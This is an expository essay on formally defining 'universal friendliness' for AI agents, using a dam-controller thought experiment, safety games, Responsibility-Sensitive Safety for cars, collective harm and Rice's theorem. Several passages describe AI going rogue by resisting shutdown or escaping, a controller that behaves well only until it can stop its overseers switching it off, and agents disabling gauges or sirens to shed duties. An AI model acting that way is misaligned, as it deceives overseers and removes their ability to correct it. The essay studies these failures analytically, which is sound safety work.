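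The omni test and the minimal criterion can give different results. If an agent in W suddenly becomes omnipotent, notices that something strange has happened and suspends itself, it passes the omni test by failing safely. It fails the minimal criterion because it could have saved the 2 million people who then drown. Omnipotence makes mass harm avoidable in every situation, even in B, and omniscience means that ignorance no longer excuses the agent in L1 and L2. With these powers, the minimal criterion would require the agent to prevent every large disaster on Earth. The omni test is closer to a ban on doing mass harm, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing.

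### The situations an agent will meet

Joe Carlsmith chose a much smaller domain in a series of essays from 2025. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls an input *dangerous* if it gives an AI a genuine option to go rogue successfully. Going rogue here means seeking power in ways that neither the AI's user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from the system it runs on. Developers can't safely test whether an AI would reject a real option to do this, so its good behaviour on safe inputs has to carry over to dangerous ones the first time.

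However, Carlsmith requires only that the AI behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not in all situations. He is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had it. That confidence doesn't depend on what Bob would do if he were omnipotent.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes the same point about corrigibility. Whether an AI is corrigible in his sense depends on its environment and level of capability, and it needn't be corrigible on every possible input. He compares this with image classifiers. A doctored picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, but the classifier may still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

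Carlsmith deliberately defines solving the alignment problem without requiring that people know how to make the most powerful possible AI safe, that they remain safe forever, or that an AI share their values completely.

If only the situations an agent meets matter, developers can make it universally friendly by either changing the agent or shrinking the domain. Carlsmith calls restricting what an AI is able to do *option control*. At the reservoir, engineers could fit a stop that prevents the gates from releasing enough water to flood the valley. The agent's motives would stay the same, but L2 would no longer be dangerous. However, the agent would count as universally friendly only while the stop remained in place.

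The domain also grows as AI improves. Carlsmith points out that a superintelligence with strong powers of manipulation might be dangerous in any extended conversation, and one that was good at hacking might be dangerous on most computer systems. A new agent can therefore do the same job in the same place as its predecessor and still encounter more situations in which it could be dangerous. Even if it has the same motives, it may not be friendly across the larger domain.

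Carlsmith's domain is also too narrow for the minimal criterion. Bystander's silence in W is not an attempt to gain power, so a list of opportunities to go rogue might leave W out.

### Whether far-fetched situations should count

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree about whether a failure in a far-fetched situation matters if the situation will never arise. The answer depends partly on what makes the situation far-fetched.

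Some situations are rigged against the agent. For example, a siren might be wired to explosives while every gauge looks normal. Every agent fails in some situation of this kind, so we learn little about an agent from such a failure.

In other cases, the world is ordinary but the agent has more knowledge or power than usual. For example, a controller might sound the alarm only because the council would otherwise switch it off. It would act like Careful until it gained the power to stop the council from doing so. A failure in that situation would show that the controller's good conduct depended on the council's power, which is useful to know even if the situation never arises. Situations like this belong in S, at least up to the powers the agent might plausibly acquire.

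Extending S to omnipotence is harder to justify. The rocket analogy works because a fault in conventional software often has a traceable cause that may also affect ordinary flights. An AI that learned its behaviour in training, like the classifier that misreads doctored pictures, may behave strangely on extreme inputs for reasons that don't affect ordinary ones. The omni test is therefore better as a way to find hidden assumptions in a design than as part of the definition of friendliness.

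### One agent for every situation

These two statements contain the same quantifiers in a different order:

∀s ∃π: F(π, s)

∃π ∀s: F(π, s)

The upper formula means that for every situation, some agent is friendly in it. The lower one means that a single agent is friendly in all of them, which is a much stronger claim.

Under the minimal criterion, the weaker claim, that for each situation some agent passes, is automatically true. If some strategy prevents mass harm in situation s, an agent that follows it passes, and if no strategy does, every agent passes vacuously. A developer who shows that there is a suitable agent for each danger has therefore proved only what the definition already guarantees.

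Sometimes the stronger claim follows from the weaker one. Suppose that whether an agent is friendly in s depends only on the action it takes in s, and that the agent can tell all the situations apart. For each s, choose an agent πₛ that is friendly in s, and define a new policy:

π\*(s) = the action that πₛ takes in s

In every situation, π\* does what some agent that is friendly in that situation would do, so it is friendly in all of them. At the reservoir, Bystander is friendly in Q and Delayer is friendly in W. A policy that copies Bystander in Q and Delayer in W repairs the dam and sounds the alarm. Both agents open the gates in B, so if the policy copies either of them there, it is the same as Careful, even though neither Bystander nor Delayer is universally friendly.

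If S is infinite, making all these choices at once may require the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The axiom is not needed if the possible actions come in a numbered list, because the policy can always take the friendly action with the lowest number.

L1 and L2 show why the agent must be able to tell situations apart. The assembled policy would have to open the gates in L1 and shut them in L2, but it can't, because the gauges read the same in both. If the residents installed one agent that opens the gates and another that shuts them, whoever chose which one took control would need information that the gauges don't provide.

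When friendliness depends only on the current action, a deterministic policy that is friendly in every situation exists if and only if:

∀o ∃a ∀s that produces o: action a is friendly in s

Here o is everything the agent has observed. For each possible o, there must be one action that is friendly in every situation compatible with o. The agent doesn't have to identify the situation exactly. If W has a thousand variants that differ only in the colour of the control room, sounding the alarm is friendly in all of them.

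The assembly can also fail if friendliness depends on later actions. Suppose that for each day there is an agent that puts off repairing the dam until the next day and then repairs it. Each agent may be friendly on its own day, but a policy that copies the current day's agent every day never repairs the dam. Even where the assembly works, it may produce a policy that no program can compute in time.

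### A suitable proportion

People call a friend honest even if the friend once lied, so "every" may be too strict for ordinary words about character. Philosophers have found a similar problem with *dispositions* such as fragility. On a simple account, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raise several problems for such accounts, and Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains two that bear on friendliness.

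A sturdy concrete block that survives heavy blows may still have an "Achilles' heel" and shatter if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. The block isn't fragile, even though one kind of fall breaks it. A crystal glass may survive one kind of fall and still be fragile. To be fragile, an object therefore has to break in more than one kind of fall, but it doesn't have to break in all of them.

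Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is dropped. The corresponding definition of friendliness would be:

π is disposed to be friendly ⇔ F(π, s) is true in a suitable proportion of the situations in S

This allows one agent to be friendlier than another, whereas "every" allows no degrees, as Vetter notes of conditionals about fragility.

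Vetter also shows that the result depends on what counts as one case. Imagine a glass that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in any kind of fall. On the standard analysis, there is no kind of fall in which the glass *would* break, because in some equally close possibilities it doesn't. The proportion of kinds in which it would break is therefore zero, although the glass is plainly fragile. Vetter instead treats each complete possible course of the world as a separate case, and the glass breaks in about 99 per cent of these. Similarly, suppose a controller sounds the alarm with 99 per cent probability in every kind of leak. If a situation is a kind of leak, the controller is friendly in none of them, but if a situation includes how chance turns out, it is friendly in 99 per cent.

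A proportion also depends on how we count situations. Dividing W into a thousand variants changes the count without changing anything at the dam. If S is infinite, we can't simply count, so someone has to choose a way to measure its parts. And the proportion matters only if nobody deliberately chooses the situation. Few people look for the one fall that a crystal glass would survive, but someone who wants to flood the valley has good reason to look for the one situation in which the dam's controller fails.

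### A weighted average

Another option is to give each situation a weight and take an average. There is a model for this in the study of intelligence. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, build on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which has this form:

Υ(π) = ∑ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which keeps the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a broad definition, so they made the set of environments as large as they could.

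For friendliness, we can count F as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, and use positive weights w(s) that add up to 1:

Φ(π) = ∑ w(s) · F(π, s), summed over all s in S

Φ reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the agent is friendly in every situation. Unlike the all-or-nothing definition, it also ranks agents that fall short. With weights of 0.6 for Q, 0.3 for W and 0.1 for B, Careful scores 1, Bystander 0.7 and Delayer 0.4.

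The ranking depends on the weights, and a situation's complexity is a poor guide to its importance. A situation whose shortest program is 30 bits longer than another's counts about a billionth as much, even if millions of people would die in it. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Alexander and Hutter observe that one could measure chess ability this way by choosing a language in which chess environments are easiest to program. Similarly, a developer could raise a controller's score by choosing a language with short programs for the situations it handles well.

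Alexander and Hutter extend the measure by letting environments give negative rewards, or punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image with rewards and punishments swapped. They prove that if each environment and its mirror image are equally complex in the language, an agent that ignores rewards and punishments scores zero.

If we take the reward to be the welfare of the people affected, this result means that a sponge scores zero, which seems fairer than counting it as friendly everywhere under the minimal criterion. But a controller that always sounds the alarm during a leak, without taking account of how people fare, also scores zero. For every valley that the siren saves, the domain contains a mirror valley that it harms equally. An agent can score above zero over such a large domain only if it responds to the effects on people.

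### A limit on probability

A third option is to limit the chance of failure in a situation drawn at random from those the agent is likely to meet:

probability that F(π, s) is false ≤ δ

Small risks add up across situations, as they do over the steps of a single run. Suppose an agent faces a million situations and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in each. Its chance of never failing is:

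(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

It therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. For a 99 per cent chance of no failure, the risk in each situation would have to be about one in 100 million.

These figures assume that the failures are independent. The same one-in-a-million risk in each situation is compatible with very different overall results.

| How the failures are related | Chance of no failure | Failures, if any occur |
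|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 37% | usually one or two |
| One shared flaw causes all of them | 99.9999% | one million |
| At most one can occur | 0% | exactly one |

The expected number of failures is one in each row. If a million dams use copies of the same program, a shared flaw is a serious possibility. Disaster is then very unlikely, but it would affect all the dams at once. A limit on the risk in each situation doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer who wants to know the chance of universal friendliness also needs to know what the failures have in common.

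### Goods that depend on what would have happened

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for not relying on probability alone. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that love, honesty and respect require good treatment across a range of possible circumstances as well as in the actual ones. In *Restating the claims*, he connects each of these goods to a simpler benefit. Love provides care, honesty provides truth-telling, and respect provides restraint. People who love you must care for you as things are and be disposed to care for you if things were different.

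These other circumstances can be extremely unlikely. Pettit's example comes from a comedy by Oscar Wilde, in which a man's name matters to the woman he wants to marry. If your partner would stop caring for you on learning you had a name they disliked, something is missing from their love now, even if there is almost no chance that you have such a name.

Pettit explains this by contrasting nature with the will of other people. People get vaccinated to make an illness less likely, and they can't expect more than better odds against a virus. But when someone else's choice determines how they are treated, they want security against that person's whims, weakness or hostility. This is why people are glad to have the protection of the law even when everyone around them means well.

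Pettit requires the benefit to be present only in circumstances where the reasons for it still apply, nothing outweighs them, and the person is able to act on them. In the minimal criterion, Avoidable(s) serves as the condition about ability. Pettit also accepts that a disposition may not last. For example, a controller might be ready to sound the alarm in every leak that could happen today, then lose that disposition when someone updates its software tonight.

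Benjamin Ferguson replied that people value such dispositions because they make good treatment more likely. He also argued that a disposition does not protect you from someone who can give it up at will, and that people often value a loving relationship although it makes them more vulnerable overall. Pettit agrees that falling in love can make a person more vulnerable, but says he was trying to explain why improbable circumstances matter to love, not why people value it. He adds that once you depend on someone, it is much less hazardous if they love you, even if their love does not make you completely secure.

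Pettit's argument may not apply to machines. If a dam controller has no will, it may be more like a virus than a lover, and a low probability of harm may be enough. For safety, the important question is whether the agent can influence which situations arise. Suppose a controller would flood the valley only in one very rare situation. If it only reacts to the water level, that rarity protects the residents, and a limit on the probability of flooding may be adequate. But if the controller can bring the situation about, its rarity in the past doesn't protect them, and they have good reason to insist on friendliness in every situation the controller could reach.

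## Why passing every step may not add up

A claim of universal friendliness would be easier to check if one could take each situation separately and look only at the agent's next action. A one-step version of the minimal criterion might read:

F₁(π, s) ⇔ (some action in s avoids mass harm at that step ⇒ the action π takes in s avoids it at that step)

Delayer passes this test in Q because putting off the repair kills nobody at that step. It passes vacuously in B, and it passes in W by sounding the alarm. By this test it is therefore universally friendly over Q, B and W, although its delay leads to 2 million deaths. Delayer fails the original criterion in Q because that criterion covers the whole future.

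Enlarging the domain doesn't help, because Q and B are already in it. The problem arises because F₁ is applied to the delay and the flood separately. The delay is excused because nobody has died yet, and the flood is excused because it is too late to prevent it.

F₁ also fails to rule out slow harm, just as the threshold did when each year's deaths were counted separately. Making the number of deaths so far part of the situation fixes this. An agent that needlessly lets 400,000 people die each year then fails in the third year, because it could have kept the total at 800,000.

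### Giving up an ability

Delayer causes its own inability in B, and an agent can disable itself in other ways. Suppose a controller sells its siren in the spring to save on maintenance. The sale kills nobody. When a leak starts in the autumn, the controller cannot warn anyone. The deaths are then unavoidable, so the controller passes, as the garden sprinkler does.

On the know-how reading, an agent can also excuse itself by choosing ignorance. If a new gauge would show whether the agent is in L1 or L2, the agent can unplug it and then pass whatever it does with the gates. If designers train a controller to satisfy F₁ with as little effort as possible, it may learn to get rid of its sirens and gauges, because losing each one removes a duty.

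People don't accept this excuse from one another. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time could still have avoided driving drunk. One fix is to borrow the condition from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* and withdraw the excuse if, at any earlier time, the agent had a strategy to prevent the outcome. But Delayer then fails in B whether it opens the gates or keeps them shut, so the test gives it no reason to save the remaining million.

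Forbidding the agent to give up any ability would be too strict. If engineers fit a stop that prevents the gates from flooding the valley, the agent loses an ability and the residents are safer. A controller may also sell an old siren after installing a better one. The rule should require only that the agent can still guarantee, after each step, that no mass harm will happen.

### The safe region

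Computer scientists study guarantees of this kind with *safety games*, in which two players move from position to position on a graph. Under the definition in *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012), the first player wins if play never leaves a given set of acceptable positions. For the reservoir, the first player is the agent, and the second stands for other people, other machines and chance. A position is acceptable if no mass harm has happened. The *safe region* R is the set of positions from which the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the second player does.

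*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) computes this region by working backwards from the bad positions. Let A₀ be the set of positions in which mass harm has happened. Each round produces a larger set, Aₖ₊₁, by adding two kinds of position to Aₖ:

- positions where the agent moves and every action leads into Aₖ
- positions where others move and at least one of their moves leads into Aₖ

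The procedure stops when a round adds no new positions, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many positions. Every position outside the final set is safe. At the reservoir, the procedure takes three rounds.

| Round | Situations removed | Actions forbidden in the situations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, because both actions lead to mass harm | staying silent in W |
| 2 | none | delaying in Q, because it leads to B |
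| 3 | none | no further actions |

Q and W remain in the safe region, along with the quiet situations that follow a repair or a successful alarm. A better one-step test requires the agent to stay there:

F_R(π, s) ⇔ (s ∈ R ⇒ every situation that can follow π's action in s is in R)

Like F₁, this test covers only the next step, but an agent that starts in R and passes F_R in every situation there never reaches a situation with mass harm. Each pass means that its next situation is also in R, so by induction it is still in R after any number of steps, and no situation in R contains mass harm. A suitable action always exists, because the procedure would have removed any situation without one.

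The reverse also holds. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) points out that a strategy is not winning if it allows play to leave the region. On the guarantee reading, an agent therefore passes F_R throughout R exactly when it passes the minimal criterion throughout R. The two tests can still disagree about a single situation, because an agent may take a safe first step and make a mistake later.

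The same paper describes the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action that keeps play in the region. In Q it allows only the repair, but on an ordinary day it may allow hundreds of actions. The test therefore restricts the agent no more than the guarantee requires.

With full observation, the agent doesn't need to remember the past. In a finite safety game, a single Markovian strategy, which *Games on Graphs* (2024) calls *memoryless*, wins from every position in the safe region. *Parity and Streett Games with Costs* (2012) calls such a region a *trap*, because the second player can't force play out of it. The agent can pick any listed action in each situation. In safety games, therefore, if every situation has a suitable agent, then one agent is suitable for every situation.

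When the agent cannot observe everything, the procedure has to work with sets of situations that the agent cannot tell apart. L1 and L2 would both be in the safe region if the agent could distinguish them, but the set {L1, L2} is not, because either action floods the valley in one of them. The next round forbids earlier actions that could lead to this set, such as unplugging the gauge. It likewise forbids selling the only siren if a leak might follow. Working with sets makes the game much larger, since 20 situations can form about a million different sets.

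The safe region gives no guidance for an agent that is already outside it. In B, F_R has the same gap as the minimal criterion and passes both Careful and Hoarder.

### Safety and liveness

An agent can also stay in the safe region forever without helping anyone. Suppose the dam needs a repair to supply clean water but is in no danger of collapse. An agent that puts off the repair every day stays in the safe region even though it never repairs the dam.

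Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, explain why harm and benefit differ in this way. They describe one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Informally, a *safety* property means that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness* property means that some good thing eventually does. Their formal definitions are:

Safety: ∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

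Liveness: ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, α is any finite sequence of states, and β is any infinite continuation. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

"Fewer than 1 million people ever die in floods" is a safety property, because no later event can undo the millionth death. "Every village eventually gets clean water" is a liveness property, because the pipes could still arrive next year no matter how long the villagers have waited. A check that only rules out steps causing irreparable violations can therefore never catch an agent that keeps postponing the work.

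Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property. An agent that breaks the promise "Every village gets clean water within ten years" does so at a definite moment. The backwards procedure can then forbid any delay that would make it impossible to finish in time.

A promise with no deadline needs a different method of proof. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety rely on something that stays true throughout, as membership of R does, while proofs of liveness use a "well-foundedness argument". A simple version uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever, such as the number of villages without clean water. Designers could require this number to fall every year until it reaches zero. That would guarantee the benefit, but it is stricter than the promise, because an agent that spent a year mending a pump and then connected every village would fail the requirement.

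Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the set of sequences for which every finite beginning can be extended to a member of P. This is the smallest safety property that includes P. Let L be the set of sequences that are in P or outside P̄. The intersection of P̄ and L is P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning either can be extended to a member of P or has only continuations outside P̄, and both kinds of continuation are in L.

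Any definition of friendliness that is a list of acceptable histories therefore splits into a part that forbids irreparable harm and a part that requires eventual good. The minimal criterion as a whole is not such a list, because whether harm was avoidable depends on what else the agent could have done, which a single history doesn't show. But when mass harm is avoidable, the criterion is only a safety requirement, so a sponge can satisfy it.

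### Safe distances between cars

Like the guarantee reading, the safe region depends on which events the model includes. If the model includes a meteorite that could destroy the dam on any day, no situation is safe. Cars face this problem constantly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out a collision. A car could avoid all such positions only by staying parked.

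They developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at the driving technology company Mobileye. Following the legal idea of a duty of care, RSS considers only those actions by other road users that a careful driver could reasonably expect. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a car that stops dead because a comet hits it. RSS leaves this case out, and the driver behind is not responsible for the resulting crash.

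The simplest case is one car following another along a single lane. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and only then brakes, at no less than b_min. The smallest safe distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

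If this is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the weakest and strongest braking are 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes. By then it is travelling at 22 m/s, so it needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres, and the safe distance is:

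21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must make a *proper response*. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not start again until the gap is safe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car keeps to the assumptions. The rear car starts with a safe gap and can't hit the front car while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the formula leaves just enough room for the proper response, which ends either with a safe gap or with the car stopped until the gap is safe. The argument then starts again. The states with a safe gap, together with those the car passes through during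 a proper response, work like the safe region at the reservoir.

The induction matters because of what the paper calls "butterfly effects". A harmless-looking manoeuvre could start a chain of events that ends in a crash ten minutes later, much as the delay in Q ends in the breach. A car can check its present distance even though nobody can simulate every possible future. Hasuo describes the general pattern as pairing a condition one can check now with a response that keeps the car safe from then on.

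The rules must also be compatible. A car with several others around it works out the proper response to each one separately, and each response limits how much the car may accelerate. It can satisfy them all by obeying the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this could easily fail if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front.

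The guarantee depends on its assumptions, including how hard the car ahead can brake. Weast's *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety* lists maximum braking of about 8.2 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic and 12.6 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. Behind the Porsche, the safe distance in the example rises from 56.5 to 65.6 metres. Allowing for infinitely strong braking would mean treating every car ahead as stationary and leaving 81.5 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would stop traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values.

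Hasuo suggests using such rules to supervise a driving program that is too complex to verify. The complex program drives while the safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and makes the proper response. Replacing the complex program would not affect the proof. However, each rule covers one type of traffic scenario, and Hasuo warns that there are a huge number of these types.

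### Not causing accidents and avoiding them

One objection to RSS as a model of friendliness is that it formalises not causing accidents rather than avoiding them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that their goal is for the car never to be part of the cause of an accident. Hasuo thinks a world without accidents is unrealistic because other drivers may break the rules, and recommends RSS partly as a way to settle who is liable.

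A child chasing a ball at 10 km/h may run out from behind a parked car. To rule out a collision, a passing car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 metres away from the parked cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too defensive. Under their definition, the car is not responsible for hitting the child if it doesn't accelerate once the child is visible, brakes after its response time, and averages a lower speed than the child up to the collision. But the car would fail a version of the minimal criterion for single deaths, because driving more slowly would have saved the child.

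The fifth and last of the informal rules behind RSS goes some way towards meeting the objection. The first four tell a car not to hit others from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, and to take care where visibility is poor. The fifth says that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Applied to the reservoir, it might read:

F(π, s) ⇔ (π could avoid mass harm in s without causing another disaster ⇒ π avoids it)

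This requires the agent to sound the alarm in W, although others caused the leak. It may also require diverting the flood onto the town of 600,000, depending on whether those deaths count as another disaster. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates RSS rules into a logic based on Horty's idea of dominance, partly to expose ambiguities that are easy to miss in ordinary language. The fifth rule also leaves some cases open. Weast describes debris suddenly appearing in front of a car with no room to swerve, and does not say what the car should do.

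### Three keepers and one flood

RSS's designers argue that there will be no accidents if everyone on the road follows it. The minimal criterion does not provide a similar guarantee, because several agents can each meet it and still cause mass harm together.

Suppose three keepers each control a gate. Opening one gate does no damage, but opening any two floods the valley and kills 2 million people. The result of each keeper's choice depends on what the other two do.

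| Other gates open | This keeper opens | This keeper stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| none | no flood | no flood |
| one | flood | no flood |
| two | flood | flood |

All three keepers open their gates. None could have prevented the flood alone, since the other two gates were enough to cause it, so each keeper passes vacuously, even on the hindsight reading. On the more lenient guarantee reading, a keeper who opens a gate passes even if only one other keeper does the same, because keeping the gate shut would not have been safe against every choice by the others.

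Dividing the deaths among the keepers still doesn't count any of them as doing mass harm, because each one's share is about 667,000, below the threshold of 1 million. The same problem arises even when each agent's choice changes how many people die. If a thousand controllers each let 1,000 people die, none does mass harm under the definition, but together they let a million people die.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the idea that each person is responsible for a fixed share of a joint result. He also argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. On this view, each keeper acts wrongly because the three acts together flood the valley.

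Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumes there is an easy, practical way to get from the effects of a set of acts to responsibility for a single act. The choice of set matters. If it includes a fourth keeper, whose gate only waters a field, it is still true that the four together flooded the valley. One could instead look for the smallest groups that could have prevented the flood. Any two of the three keepers form such a group, and the fourth belongs to none.

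According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Ben Eggleston thought Parfit's argument implied that merely taking part in a harmful set of acts matters morally, which would conflict with Parfit's rejection of fixed shares. Petersson replies that "its effects" need not mean the effects of one act alone, so an act can be wrong because of the set's effects even if participation doesn't matter in itself.

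Parfit later wrote, in a rough 1988 draft called *What We Together Do*, that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. Like Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, he separated what a person objectively ought to do from what they ought to do on the evidence. In his example, rising water threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, with each shaft equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is the right choice on the evidence, even though one of the other two gates would certainly save all ten.

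For the keepers, the verdict depends mostly on this distinction. Suppose each of the other two keepers independently has a 50 per cent chance of opening their gate. Opening a gate then raises the chance of a flood from 25 to 75 per cent. Even if each of the others has a 99 per cent chance of opening, opening a gate adds about 2 percentage points, or roughly 40,000 expected deaths. Dominance also favours keeping the gate shut, without any probabilities, since doing so is never worse and is better if exactly one other gate is open. Each keeper can therefore individually fail a criterion that treats the others' choices as part of what the keeper doesn't know.

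Neither approach covers every case. Parfit discusses a coordination problem from the philosopher Donald Regan. In a version with deaths added, two keepers must each choose the east or the west channel. If both choose west, nobody dies. If both choose east, 1 million people die, and if they choose differently, 2 million die. When both choose east, each keeper passes, because neither could have done better given the other's choice and neither channel dominates the other. Yet nobody would have died if both had chosen west. East was also the right choice on the evidence if each keeper had good reason to expect the other to choose it.

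One reply is to place the requirement on the group. Parfit writes that act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, could add that *we* act wrongly if together we could have done better. He credits the philosopher Frank Jackson with the observation that the two people together have an alternative that neither has alone. There is no contradiction in saying that each acts rightly and the group acts wrongly, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. With π_C for the combined policies of a group C, the minimal criterion becomes:

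F(π_C, s) ⇔ (the members of C could together avoid mass harm from s ⇒ no outcome of π_C from s is in H)

The three keepers fail this test, and so do the two who choose east. But Parfit also holds that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so the test doesn't determine what any keeper should do. He thinks two well-informed people in Regan's case would both aim for the best outcome because it stands out, unless, for example, a joker had credibly told each of them that the other would choose differently.

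The group test is easiest to apply when one developer supplies all the agents, because that developer can choose their combined policy. It is harder to apply when the agents come from different developers. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligent AI would remain dangerous "regardless of the alignment of single systems", because people could build other systems without safeguards.

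RSS is a possible model for how separate makers could divide a group's duty among its members. Each car may assume that the others behave responsibly, but Hasuo adds that it must also behave as the others assume. Without this second condition, the assumptions can lead to disaster. If each of the three keepers assumes that the other two gates will stay shut, each concludes that opening one gate is harmless, and all three open their gates.

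A rule that all three gates must stay shut meets both conditions. So does a rule that only the first keeper may open a gate, but it leaves less room for error. One keeper can break the first rule without flooding the valley, whereas under the second, if the first keeper's gate is already open and either of the others opens theirs, 2 million people die.

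## Whether the universal property can be proved or tested

The rule that all three gates stay shut protects the valley only if the keepers follow it. If the keepers are programs, their developers need to show that each one will obey the rule in every situation it may meet. They can try to prove this from the program's code, or run the program and watch what it does. Mathematicians have proved theorems about the limits of both methods, but several recent papers claim more than those theorems support.

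### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program T and any input I, whether T eventually stops on I or runs forever. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered.

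Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input. "Opens the gates on some reading" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a given program has the property.

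The proof uses a checker for the property to build a checker for halting. Suppose the property is friendliness, and a program that never does anything counts as friendly. Any unfriendly program will serve for the proof, such as one that always floods the valley. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then floods the valley. The new program is friendly if T never halts on I, because it never floods the valley, and unfriendly if T does halt. A checker for friendliness could therefore determine whether T halts on I, but no program can do this in general.

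If doing nothing counts as unfriendly instead, as it does in W, the new program should run T on I and then act like Careful, so it is friendly if and only if T stops. The proof needs only one friendly program and one unfriendly one, so replacing the minimal criterion with a richer one such as total alignment doesn't avoid the theorem.

### The harming problem

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They define a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running program R on input D harms humans. The input can be as complex as the state of the world. The *harming problem* is to decide Harm(R, D) for every R and D.

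The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then runs HarmHumans(), an explicit procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. T is isolated from the outside world and can do no harm by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. A program that computed Harm, the function that determines whether a given program harms people, would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

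"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines Control(R, D), which lets a program R run on input D if and only if doing so is harmless. The paper assumes that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program on any input, and concludes that containing such a machine is an incomputable problem.

The harming problem concerns one input at a time. To get universal friendliness, or at least universal harmlessness, we have to add a quantifier:

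R is harmless ⇔ ∀D: Harm(R, D) is false

This is also undecidable. Anyone who could accurately simulate both R and the world would eventually find any harm that R does by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. But no procedure can confirm the harmlessness of every harmless program, because the search never reaches a point where it has ruled out harm.

The result about control also depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' requirement that the control both stop harmful runs and allow all others. A more cautious control could block every program that it can't show to be harmless. Such controls exist, since one that blocks everything would qualify. But blocking can lead to bad outcomes under the minimal criterion. For example, if the control in W has not cleared the dam's program by the time the water arrives, nobody sounds the alarm.

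### Behaviour and running time

Rice's theorem does not account for how long a program takes to run, which can matter a great deal when the program controls a dam. Fox (2024) bases an objection to Alfonseca and colleagues on this limitation in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox calls any set of programs a *trait*. A trait is semantic if, for every function, it includes either all or none of the programs that compute that function, and syntactic otherwise. Fox proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. Some syntactic traits, such as having exactly ten internal states, are decidable, but others are not.

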